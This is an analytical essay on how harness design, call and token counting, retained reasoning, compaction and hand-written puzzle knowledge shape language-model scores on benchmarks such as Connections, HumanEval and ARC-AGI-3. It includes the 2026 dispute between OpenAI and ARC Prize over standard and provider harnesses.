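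Majority voting beat both debate and Reflexion on four of the five question sets and matched them on the fifth. Debate stopped improving because its participants' responses grew more alike in each round, so later calls added little new. Reflexion came last, though it did far better when it used the answer key to decide when to stop, as in the earlier self-correction experiments. GPT-4 was a poor substitute for the key. When asked whether an answer was right, it rejected only 16% of the wrong answers to school mathematics problems and 3% of those to general-knowledge questions.

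In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues applied a similar test to HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with example tests. In their simple method, they asked GPT-4 for a program, ran the example tests and, if the program failed, asked again up to four times with increasing randomness.

| System, all with GPT-4 | Solved | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
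| One call per problem | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Up to five tries | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| LDB, which debugs the code step by step | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| Reflexion | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LATS, which searches a tree of attempts | 88.0% | $134.50 |

None of the elaborate systems was clearly better than trying again, and LATS cost 55 times as much. But a single call solved nearly 90% of the problems, so the elaborate systems had little room to improve on it. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that such systems may help more on harder programming tasks.

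The models in both comparisons are old, but a newer study had similar results. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) tested four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on questions that require chaining several facts together. The study set the same limit on reasoning tokens for a single call and for five multi-call designs. The table gives average accuracy for the single call and three of the designs. "Sequential" splits the question into steps, and "best of several" has a judge choose among independent answers.

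| Limit on reasoning tokens | Single call | Sequential | Debate | Best of several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

With a limit of 100 tokens, the models could hardly reason at all. At 1,000, a single call scored higher than every multi-call design, and at 10,000, debate and best of several had almost caught up. Designs with the same limit didn't always use the same number of tokens. At the 1,000 limit, Gemini 2.5 Flash showed about 500 tokens of reasoning in the sequential system and about 250 in a single call, though the single call scored higher.

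Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let Y be the right answer, C everything that a single call can see, and M the messages that one call passes to the next. Since the system produces M from C, M can't contain more information about Y:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

The theorem is sound, but it matters only if later calls don't include the original question, and in several of the designs they do. It also concerns information, whereas most puzzles are hard because of the computation they require. The clues of a sudoku determine the whole solution, but the model still has to find it. The theorem also doesn't cover loops like the one in Connections, where a message from an answer key adds information that C never contained.

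The theorem also assumes that a model makes full use of its context. The sequential system overtook the single call when Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context with random words, but not when they only added irrelevant sentences.

Doyle's Actor makes 41 calls before its first guess. With that many calls, the plain loop could have produced 20 guesses at two calls each and submitted the most common one. None of Doyle's arms does this, so nobody knows how much of Actor's lead over the simpler prompts would remain. Evidence from other tasks suggests that some of it would disappear, though voting would probably help little with the connections that GPT-4o never found.

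### What counts as one call

A reasoning model that writes 50,000 hidden tokens before it answers produces more than seven times as much text in one call as GPT-4 did in all 100 of its attempts at a Game of 24 puzzle. This still counts as a single call because the model receives no outside input while it works, but it is no longer a low-compute baseline.

Parallel attempts are harder to classify. If a company runs eight attempts behind one request and returns the best, its customer sees one call, but a researcher who did the same by hand would report eight. A model's score can also depend on how much computing power it uses, so a reader can't tell from the model's name alone which score to expect. On ARC's semi-private puzzles, o3 scored 75.7% within the organisers' spending limit and 87.5% in a configuration that used 172 times as much computing power.

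A single request can also return several visible responses. Greenblatt usually asked for 16 or 32 programs at a time, so 8,000 programs may have taken as few as 250 requests. Wang and colleagues count each response as a separate query, which is the sensible choice here because each response is a new attempt at the puzzle.

A call that only reformats an answer matters little by comparison. Doyle's plain loop makes one such call per guess, which doubles the number of calls without adding an attempt. Such a call can still affect the score, though. Tran and Kiela examined 72 questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash got wrong in a single call and right in the sequential system. In nine of them, the right answer appeared in the single call's reasoning but not in its final reply. A second call that read the reasoning might have recovered the answer, but one that sees only the final reply can safely be treated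 as formatting.

### Calls, tokens, money, time and moves

Calls are easy to count and to plan in advance, but they treat a ten-word reply and a 50,000-token one as equal.

Token counts measure the work done more closely, which is why Wang and colleagues prefer them. The total should include the text the model reads. Yao and colleagues list only 1,400 prompt tokens per puzzle for Tree of Thoughts, but a cost of $0.74 implies about 14,000 at GPT-4's 2023 prices. Short calls that resend the same instructions can add tokens in this way. Tran and Kiela's limit covers only reasoning tokens, so it leaves out the messages between calls, which favours multi-call designs. Token counts also don't account for model size, and a token from a small model takes much less computation than one from a large model.

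Dollar cost accounts for both the size of the model and the different prices of input and output tokens, but prices change while the system stays the same. LATS cost Kapoor and colleagues $134.50 with the April 2024 version of GPT-4 and $360.02 with the June 2023 version. They therefore recommend using dollar cost to choose a product, but advise against using it for scientific comparisons between models. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots score against cost per task and shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, which at least keeps very expensive searches from topping the list unnoticed.

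Elapsed time matters to someone waiting for an answer, but it doesn't reliably measure how much computation a system uses. A hundred parallel samples may take no longer than one, and a busy server can slow down a system that does very little computation. In an extreme case from Kapoor and colleagues' tests, LATS was still working on a single programming problem after five hours.

The rules of a puzzle count game actions, such as guesses and moves, and this count allows a comparison with human players. It leaves out everything the model does between actions, so a perfect game of Connections gets the same score whether it took four calls or four hundred.

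## What the model remembers between calls

Splitting a puzzle across several calls can also lower a score. Each call starts with only what the program sends, so the model may lose what it has already worked out, including its hidden reasoning.

On some puzzles, such as MAKER's Tower of Hanoi, the model doesn't need to remember earlier calls, because the current position and a supplied strategy determine the next move. But in a game whose rules the model has to discover by playing, it needs the earlier turns because they contain the evidence for the rules.

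### What a harness can carry forward

Suppose a model is playing an unfamiliar game and finds that stepping on a green tile opens a door. A harness can carry this discovery into later calls in several forms:

| What the program sends back | What the model sees later |
|---|---|
| Actions and their results | It moved left, and here are the boards before and after |
| Visible notes | "Green tile opens door" |
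| Private reasoning | The explanations it considered, why it rejected some, and what it planned to try next |
| A summary | A shortened account of the game so far |

Any harness can store and resend actions and visible notes, since they are ordinary text. Companies hide private reasoning, so a harness can keep it only through a feature that the company provides. With OpenAI's Responses API, the program sends the identifier of the previous response, and the earlier reasoning stays available to the model. The tester never sees the text of this retained reasoning.

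The history of a long game eventually exceeds the space available for it. The simplest remedy is rolling truncation, in which the harness deletes the oldest messages to make room for new ones. If the model learned about a green tile on its fifth move and never wrote it down again, it loses that knowledge when the harness deletes that move. Compaction instead replaces the long history with a summary, and the model continues from there. The summary can keep important early discoveries that truncation would delete, though it may omit some of them.

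A harness can also store the full history outside the context window and let the model search it with code. Alexis Fox and co-authors took first place in ARC Prize's 2026 competition for a paper on this approach (Faisal 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

Giving a model more of its move history doesn't always help. In Su and colleagues' Tower of Hanoi test, the program kept every move in the prompt, but the models still got stuck in loops. An earlier benchmark of six simple visual games, *ING-VP* (2024), tested models with and without a history of their moves. Its best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 3.37%, so low that memory could make little visible difference.

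### ARC-AGI-3

Much better evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026. The two earlier ARC tests used still grids, whereas this one uses turn-based games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that a model receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a list of legal actions at each step, but no rules or stated goal. According to *Benchmarking Agent*, ARC Prize's documentation for the test software, the model replies with the name of one action, adding a pair of coordinates if the action is a click on the grid.

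A test that requires the model to work out the rules by seeing what its actions do cannot be run in a single call. The useful comparison is between multi-call loops that keep different information from one call to the next.

The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with a human baseline, then combines the results across levels and games. A model scores 100% if it completes every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline. The formula gives less credit for brute-force play and more weight to harder levels than to introductory ones. It counts only actions, so the time a model spends thinking between them doesn't lower its score.

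ARC Prize set the baseline by testing about 500 members of the public. For each level, it took the median number of actions among people who completed it. This excludes people who gave up, so 100% is a higher standard than average human play. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48%. ARC Prize also says that humans can solve all the games. This is consistent with OpenAI's estimate if somebody solved each game but few people efficiently solved every game they tried.

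Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize bases its official scores on a separate, semi-private set, which had 55 games when it tested Claude Opus 4.8. It sends those games to AI companies' models only under agreements that the companies won't keep the data.

Scores on the two sets aren't interchangeable, and it isn't clear which set is harder. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* describes the public games as harder, with lower expected scores. But a commenter in the online discussion *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* quotes the paper that accompanied the launch as calling the public set "materially easier than the private set". Results from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fit the launch paper better. In July 2026, the model scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

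### OpenAI turns on two settings

Those scores were surprisingly low for a model that had beaten *Pokémon FireRed* and solved open problems in mathematics. ARC Prize had already studied similar failures by earlier models in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, writing out a winning strategy for each public game and having coding agents compare the models' recorded reasoning with it. OpenAI's researchers took up the idea, examined GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts, and published their findings on July 29, 2026, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*.

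They traced much of the trouble to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and the brief notes it had written beside them, but not the plans or insights behind them, so it had to interpret the game again on every turn.

The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A 64-by-64 board has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the conversation could hold at most 42 boards. If a model needed a hundred moves to learn a game, the harness would have deleted more than half of them by the end. Truncation also keeps the context nearly full for most of a long game, which OpenAI says can slightly impair performance.

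OpenAI then rebuilt the test loop with its Responses API, keeping the model's reasoning between calls and using compaction instead of truncation. On the public set, GPT-5.6 Sol's score at maximum reasoning effort rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model generated a sixth as many output tokens. It spent less time thinking before each action because it no longer had to start over. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

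A 25-point rise on 25 games is too large to come from one lucky game. If each game counts equally, it equals about six games going from zero to a full score. But OpenAI reports only the combined gain from retained reasoning and compaction, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

Press accounts made the gain look even bigger. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives 7.8% as the model's score in the official harness. Comparing that semi-private figure with 38.3% makes a threefold rise look fivefold. The headline also compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with a score from different games and a different harness. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model had an official score of 30.2% at high reasoning effort, the only setting ARC Prize had time to test.

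ARC Prize answered that its official scores use a standardised approach, with no provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. The Decoder identifies a narrower disagreement over whether the official harness relied on an older, OpenAI-style interface that lacked features already present in Claude's. If it did, the harness was less neutral than it appeared, because the same code would have given one company's models better conditions than another's.

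### ARC Prize tests GPT-6 Astra both ways

In September 2026, ARC Prize ran OpenAI's next model in two harnesses and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it select notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features the developer designed for its model. For Astra, these are retained reasoning and compaction, the two settings from OpenAI's July test.

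Astra's notes in the Standard harness were dense. In one game, it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", meaning that on turn 5 the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. In another, it listed each control's coordinates and function.

ARC Prize tested six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that governs how much a model reasons before it responds. These are the scores on the semi-private set and the total cost of each run, rounded to the nearest $100:

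| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

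The best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%, but those two runs used different effort settings. When the effort setting was the same, the Provider Adapter added between 36 points at max effort and 80 points at low effort.

Scores at different effort levels span 45 points in the Standard harness but only about 3 in the Provider Adapter, less than two games' worth on a set of 55. ARC Prize's policy is to run each test once without averaging, so differences as small as 3 points could easily be chance. Effort probably mattered more in the Standard harness because Astra had to reconstruct its understanding of the game on every turn, and more reasoning helped it do so. In the Provider Adapter, its earlier work was still available, so it had much less to reconstruct.

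Reducing the reasoning effort didn't save money either. In both harnesses, the run at max effort was the cheapest and the run with no reasoning was the most expensive. ARC Prize doesn't explain this, but a model that thinks less probably takes more actions, and the program has to resend the history with each action.

The bottom row doesn't fit well with the idea that discarded reasoning was the main problem. If Astra writes no hidden reasoning at that setting, the Provider Adapter has none to retain, yet the score rises from 35.2% to 96.7%. Most of that gain would have to come from compaction or some other difference between the harnesses. A run with only one of the two features turned on would settle the question, but ARC Prize doesn't report one.

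Discarded reasoning might explain why Astra scored twice as high in the Standard harness with no reasoning as with low reasoning effort. With no hidden reasoning, the model has to write whatever it works out in its visible reply, where it can be kept as a note for later calls. At low effort, it writes some of this in hidden text that the harness discards. This explanation is a guess based on one run at each setting.

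On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and finished 3.66 times as fast. This comparison excludes games that Astra solved in only one harness. Even with the better harness, the 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, assuming the set still had 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

At max effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI systems even after the systems could finish the games.

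### Whether the standard harness changed

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private set in July, and Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness in September. The difference between these scores is a fair measure of improvement only if the harness stayed the same.

ARC Prize's September account mentions no change. Its description of the Standard harness emphasises notes, but OpenAI's July post already refers to brief notes that accompany the moves. ARC Prize had changed the default instructions earlier, around the beginning of June. Its thread *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* links to a revised prompt that explicitly invites the model to write down context to carry forward alongside its action. The change therefore affects comparisons with models tested in the spring more than the comparison between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra.

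Spending limits could matter more. Opus 4.8 exceeded ARC Prize's $10,000 limit on the semi-private games, and the same thread announced a hard maximum cost per game for future tests. The testing policy still caps a semi-private run at $10,000, but all twelve Astra runs cost more than that, and ARC Prize doesn't explain the exception. The cap works out to about $180 per game over 55 games, whereas Astra's best run in the Standard harness cost about $475 per game. If the limit applied to GPT-5.6 Sol and not to Astra, some of the improvement came from a larger budget. The limit would also have hurt GPT-5.6 Sol more than a model that thinks briefly, because the harness made GPT-5.6 Sol spend so much on working out the same things again.

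### The case for each harness

ARC Prize says that the Standard harness shows how models compare under "the same minimal, provider-neutral interface". The prompt contains everything needed to solve the games, and deciding what to write down is part of the task. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI (artificial general intelligence) should need no more than this. Anyone who replays a game can also read the notes the model kept.

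OpenAI replies that evaluations "rarely measure models in isolation". It trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view and with summaries of long conversations, and it runs them that way in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. So it recommends relying on tests that use the same settings. It adds that this wasn't the first time it had traced a surprisingly low score on a public benchmark to a generic harness that dropped the model's reasoning.

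OpenAI's complaint is a good one, even though the company has an obvious interest in the higher score. Identical software doesn't give models equal conditions if they were trained to work in different ways. When the harness discards everything except the visible reply, a model that keeps its conclusions in its private reasoning loses much more than one that habitually writes them in the reply.

The comparison with people is also a reason to let the model keep its reasoning between calls. ARC Prize's policy aims to give people and AI systems the same testing procedure. Its human testers had no scratch pad, but they could remember their thinking from the previous move. The Standard harness gives the model written notes but does not keep its earlier reasoning.

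ARC Prize has the better argument when the aim is to compare companies. Each Provider Adapter score measures a model together with its developer's memory software, and the tester can't inspect the reasoning that passes between calls. A company could raise its score by improving that software without changing the model.

The title of The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates its case. The 62.7% also came from a harness, because a model can't play an interactive game without one. Retained reasoning and compaction have no information about the games built in, unlike the harnesses that some teams have written for particular games, so Astra had to learn each game by playing it.

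ARC Prize now reports both scores on its leaderboard, with the harness labelled.

### Other developers' models

By December 2026, results in both harnesses were available for models from other companies. Faisal reports the Standard scores that ARC Prize released on December 4, along with Provider Adapter scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Provider Adapter figure for Claude Fable 5.2 is inferred from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model without naming the harness, but whose figures for the other three models match their Provider Adapter scores.

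| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Models from companies other than OpenAI also score lower with the Standard harness. Gemini 4 Argon drops by almost 48 points, more than either version of Astra, and Fable 5.2 drops by about 16.

The order of the models changes too. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the Standard harness and appears to trail it slightly in the Provider Adapter. All four Provider Adapter scores lie within 2.5 points of one another, so they give almost no evidence of which model plays best. The Standard scores differ clearly, but much of the difference may come from how well each model handles losing its private reasoning.

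Single scores on the results list are easy to misread for the same reason. GPT-5.6 is listed at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, a rise of 92 points in eight weeks. About 37 of those points are the difference between Astra's best scores in the two harnesses. xAI's Grok 4.7 is listed at 10.05% and a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81%. Without the harness label, a reader can't tell whether those two models failed to understand the games or understood them and then forgot.

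## Puzzle knowledge written into the harness

Many harness features, unlike retained reasoning and compaction, contain knowledge of the puzzle that a person worked out and wrote into the prompts or code. The score then measures that person's work as well as the model's.

### From rules to solver code

| What the author supplies | Example | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The rules | Doyle's Vanilla prompt | Find the kinds of connection and the groups |
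| Worked examples | The 23 solved groups in CoT-Scripted | Apply similar ideas to new words |
| Patterns of past answers | Actor's 24 templates | Find words that fit a named pattern, then choose |
| A full strategy | The Tower of Hanoi method in MAKER's prompt | Carry it out |
| Code that parses or solves the game | A replay of a person's winning moves | Little or nothing |

Even the examples can contain a lot of puzzle knowledge. Doyle's 23 examples include CAN, GEM, LIB and TAU, which begin the names of zodiac signs, and BASS, DOVE, DESERT and WIND, which each have two pronunciations. A newcomer to Connections wouldn't know that the *Times* makes groups like these. With these examples and the accompanying procedure, GPT-4o solved more puzzles, but the share it solved perfectly barely rose.

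The templates also tell the model which property to look for. One describes words that are a letter away from something else, such as CONDO, HAW, HERO and LOO, which are birds without their last letters. But naming a pattern doesn't always help. GPT-4o never found the group of words that can follow CLUB, although Actor's prompts describe that pattern and illustrate it with AGENT, CODE, SANTA and SAUCE, which can all follow SECRET. Doyle didn't test the templates separately from the rest of Actor, so nobody knows how much they contributed to its higher score.

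Harnesses with the most puzzle knowledge include built-in code that does some of the solving. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in *Schema* (2026), a harness for the ARC-AGI-3 games. The model writes a program that predicts the next board. Ready-made tools test the program against the moves so far and search for a winning sequence. The model still has to discover the rules, but it doesn't have to invent a way to check them or plan with them.

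### Why ARC Prize excludes such harnesses

ARC Prize makes the case against crediting these gains to the model in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its technical paper on the benchmark. The argument has four steps:

1. General intelligence is the ability to deal with problems for which nobody specially designed or trained the system.
2. Human instructions and hand-picked tools can raise an ARC-AGI-3 score without improving performance on anything else.
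3. A score raised in this way partly measures the intelligence of the person who designed the harness.
4. A leaderboard that is meant to show how close models are to general intelligence should therefore leave such harnesses out.

The paper distinguishes two kinds of overfitting, meaning improvement that doesn't carry over to new problems. Task-specific overfitting uses knowledge of the particular games in the test, while domain-specific overfitting uses strategies for ARC-AGI-3 games in general. To demonstrate task-specific overfitting, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

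According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Chollet also argued that ordinary people can solve the games without instructions or tools, so a truly general AI shouldn't need special prompts either.

The first step is a definition, and the replay harness proves that the second can happen, but not that most harnesses work this way. A harness that helps a model keep track of its discoveries might be just as useful in games its author has never seen. Chollet's comparison doesn't settle this, because it is about what an AGI should need, not why a particular harness helps.

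### The Duke University test

ARC Prize's main evidence is a test it ran before launch. It hired researchers, including a team at Duke University, to build general harnesses using the public games LS20, FT09 and VC33. It then tried the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't been able to see.

| Game | Opus 4.6, no harness | Opus 4.6, Duke harness |
|---|---|---|
| TR87 (a variant) | 0.0% | 97.1% |
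| BP35 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

TR87 wasn't one of the three games the Duke team had worked with, and according to the paper's account of the design, both games were new to the team. The 97.1% is therefore a success on an unseen game, although The Decoder describes the results as 97.1% on a known environment and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

ARC Prize concludes that performance on seen environments "does not translate to unseen environments". These two results don't support that conclusion, because the harness helped enormously on one new game and not at all on another. Scores for the other games might support it better, but the paper doesn't give them and describes the overall pattern only as extremely bimodal.

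The difference between the two games probably has more to do with the games and the model than with what the Duke team had seen. The company Symbolica built a different harness around Opus 4.6 and got much the same pattern, scoring 69.2% on TR87 and 0.2% on BP35.

The Duke team's later harness, PRO-LONG, also did better on BP35 with a stronger model. With Claude Fable 5, it scored 97.4% on the 25 public games, counting the better of up to two runs on each. Each game is worth 4% of the total, so a zero on BP35 would have limited the score to 96%. Both the model and the harness had changed, but the harness's instructions were still only about 30 lines long.

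### The dispute over Symbolica's agent

Symbolica announced its result on March 25, 2026, in *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*. Its agent scored 36.08% on the public games, completing 7 of the 25 games and 113 of 182 levels for $1,005. The company labelled the score unverified and compared it with 0.25% for Opus 4.6 alone. The 0.25% is the model's official launch score on the hidden games, so the two figures cover different games.

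In Symbolica's design, a main agent delegates the work to four kinds of subagent and never plays the game itself. The subagents explore, propose theories, test them and solve levels, and they share a database of findings.

Commenters in the online discussion *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* disagreed about whether the harness was general. One linked to a statement and said that in it the authors denied the harness was specific to ARC-AGI. Chollet replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told readers to look at the prompts. A former contributor to Symbolica's software, who hadn't worked on the game agent, defended the harness. The contributor said that the software works with any application, but that any harness has to explain how to use the application's tools. The contributor said the aim was to see how well an agent could do with a simple interface, "short of telling the agent any solutions".

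Both sides are partly right because they are describing different parts of the system. The underlying framework seems general. A month earlier, Symbolica had used it with the same model to score 85.28% on the static grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, according to *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026). But Symbolica wrote the game agent's prompts for ARC-AGI-3, which makes the agent domain-specific under ARC Prize's definition.

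The scores show much less sign of task-specific overfitting. Symbolica had worked with three public games before the launch, apparently the same three as the Duke team. Its published scores average 34% on those games and 36% on the other 22. The first figure should have been much higher if the prompts had contained solutions to those three games. The scores give no reason to suspect that they did, though three games are too few for a precise comparison and ARC Prize may have changed them before launch.

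### Three replies

One reply to ARC Prize is that every prompt contains human knowledge. The official launch prompt begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win," which is already more than the games reveal. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) addresses this by treating a game's description as part of the environment, so changing the description of an ARC-AGI-3 game creates a different test.

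This reply shows that no sharp line separates instructions from help, but prompts still differ greatly in how much help they give. The official prompt would suit almost any game. PRO-LONG's instructions add that most of the games have a step budget or timer, and suggest looking for connected blocks of colour that could be walls or goals. A rival harness, WorldModeler, has a prompt of about 600 lines that tells the model to write and keep updating a simulator of the game.

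Researchers can separate the effect of such advice from that of the rest of a harness by giving the advice to both agents they compare. Fox and colleagues did this when they tested PRO-LONG's main feature, a complete log of the game that the model can search with code. Their comparison agent had no log but received the same advice about the games. PRO-LONG scored an average of 18 points higher across three models, and the advice can't explain that difference.

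A second reply is that people also learn tricks from past puzzles. In Samadarshi and colleagues' study, regular Connections players found more than twice as many correct groups as novices. It seems fair to compare a model that has Doyle's templates with the regulars, and a model that has only the rules with the novices. The comparison is fair as a measure of how well each can play, but the model deserves no credit for discovering the patterns, because Doyle collected them for GPT-4o, whereas the regulars learned them from experience. The reply also has little force for ARC-AGI-3, since the human testers had never played the games.

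A third reply points to harnesses that improve themselves. Karten (2026), in *Continual Harness*, describes one that starts without the rules of the game or even a key to the colours. As it plays, the model can rewrite four parts of the harness:

- the system prompt, which holds its current strategy
- a memory of facts and possible rules
- skills, which are short programs it can reuse
- subagents for particular subtasks

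A separate model call, the Refiner, periodically rereads the record of play and corrects all four without restarting the game. Saved skills eventually produced 62% of the actions.

Using Gemini 3.1 Pro, Continual Harness scored 20.54% on the public games for $774. Hermes, a general agent that can also save memories and skills, scored 8.25% with the same model for $5,674. Hermes completed more levels, 70 to 64, but used far more actions. A level's score falls with the square of the number of actions, so a model that takes five times as many actions as the human baseline earns 4%. Karten ran each game once per harness, and the harnesses had different stopping rules, so the exact gap is uncertain.

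*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) uses a fixed harness as a control for one that changes during play, because extra attempts alone could raise the score. Automatic changes to the harness clearly helped Claude Opus 4.8 on the public ARC-AGI-3 games.

Self-improvement reduces the human contribution but doesn't eliminate it. Karten's team made three changes to Continual Harness for ARC-AGI-3, including running the Refiner whenever the model lost a game or reached a new level. These changes help the model learn, but they contain no solutions, so they are a much weaker kind of help than a strategy for the game.

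Strong models can also write code that a human author might otherwise have supplied. When ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, the model wrote a maze solver for a game called TU93, then added programs for combat and moving patrols. The game knowledge in those programs came from the model, but ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools because its human testers had no code interpreter.

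### The community leaderboard

ARC Prize keeps harness results on a separate list, the *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. These are some of its entries for the public ARC-AGI-3 games:

| Entry | Score | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tycho | 100.0% | $2,986 |
| baseline1 | 99.0% | $400 |
| Human Intelligence Harness | 95.3% | not given |
| OPINE-World | 78.4% | $1,040 |
| Continual Harness | 20.5% | $774 |
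| OpenClaw | 5.2% | $2,912 |

ARC Prize itself submitted the Human Intelligence Harness, describing it as "maximum human intelligence built into an agent harness". Its high place on the list shows that readers can't tell from a score on the public games whether the reasoning came from the model or from the people who built the harness.

These scores on the public games aren't comparable with official scores on the hidden games. Anyone can study the public games before building a harness, and ARC Prize deliberately gave the hidden ones different mechanics. The public games may also be in newer models' training data. The teams report their own scores, and ARC Prize doesn't normally check them.

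The entries are hard to compare even with one another, because the table doesn't list the model or the limit on actions. Fox and colleagues call the baseline1 agent WorldModeler. They rescored a published run of it with GPT-5.5 and a limit of 500 actions per game, and got 45.1%, less than half its leaderboard score.

Readers can make the same mistake with company announcements. NVIDIA reports that its AVO harness raised Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100%, and Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reports a rise from 30.16% to 99.95%. The lower figure is the model's official score on the hidden games, but the higher ones presumably come from the public games, since outside teams can't run the hidden ones themselves. The harnesses may well have helped a great deal, but part of each increase could come from the change of games.

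### Testing whether the help transfers

Testing a frozen harness on new puzzles would settle much of this argument. The harness's developer would stop changing it, including its prompts, tools and stopping rule. Someone else would then run it on new puzzles of the same kind, and afterwards on a different kind of puzzle. Each time, the same model would also play in a plain harness with the same budget, and the difference in scores would show how much the frozen harness helps.

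| Where the frozen harness still helps | What it probably contains |
|---|---|
| Only on puzzles its author studied | Knowledge of those particular puzzles |
| On new puzzles of the same kind | Knowledge of that kind of puzzle |
| On a different kind of puzzle too | General help, such as better memory |

Doyle's experiment meets part of this standard. The examples and templates came from puzzles published no later than March 2024, and the test puzzles began in May, so the prompts didn't contain the answers. Actor-2 meets it less clearly, because Doyle designed it after reading Actor's responses, apparently to the same 100 puzzles. Doyle didn't try any of the systems on another kind of puzzle.

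The Duke test was a good version of the first stage, but full results for each game would make it much more informative. *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) summarises ARC Prize's competition on hidden games, which provides some further evidence. The winning team, Tufa Labs, found that hand-made tools made its model perform worse and that letting the model improvise worked better. The third-placed author found that results on the public games predicted results on the hidden ones poorly. The best run of that entry had its extra machinery switched off.

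Knowledge of the domain can still be useful on new games. The second-placed entry included hard-coded rules that made exploratory clicks favour small, button-like shapes in rare colours, but ARC Prize doesn't report how much those rules contributed. All three teams used fairly small open-weight models, so the results may not apply to the strongest models.

For the second stage, the best evidence comes from NetHack, a dungeon game that can last more than 10,000 actions. Fox and colleagues let GPT-5.6 play five games in a row and recorded its best progress score, which averaged 24.5% with PRO-LONG's log and 13.5% without it. They didn't freeze the whole harness, because they had to write new instructions, including advice about NetHack's monsters and food. But both agents received that advice, so the log is the likely cause of the gain. The log therefore seems to be general help, although the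 instructions around it were specific to NetHack.

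## What a score says about capability

GPT-5.6 got nearly twice as far in NetHack with PRO-LONG's searchable log as without it, though the model was the same. Perhaps GPT-5.6 could always play that well and the plainer harness kept it from doing so, or perhaps the log supplied something the model lacks. The scores fit both descriptions, and choosing between them requires a definition of capability.

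### Capability, performance and propensity

A score records what a model did in one test, with a particular harness, budget and scoring rule. A capability is something the model can do under the right conditions. Those conditions usually include a harness, so a claim about capability has to limit how much help the harness may give. Without a limit, the claim tells us nothing about the model, because the harness could solve the puzzle without it. For example, a program that submits every possible set of four words in turn will finish any Connections puzzle within 1,820 guesses.

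A workable definition is that a model has a capability if it can do the task fairly reliably, at a cost someone would pay, in a harness that doesn't contain the solution. By this definition, GPT-5.6 showed more of what it could do when it had the NetHack log, because the log held only a record of its own play. The harness that scored 100% on ARC Prize's public games did so by replaying human moves, so its score isn't evidence of any model's capability.

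Successes are stronger evidence of capability than failures are of its absence. If a model solves a hard sudoku that it has never seen, it can almost certainly solve puzzles of that kind, since guessing is very unlikely to fill in a whole grid correctly. A failure has many more possible explanations. For instance, many of GPT-5.2's single-call requests in Waugh's test never returned an answer.

A deployed product can do better or worse than the same model in a test. It may have better memory and tools, but it also has safeguards and usage limits, and its users vary in how well they write prompts.

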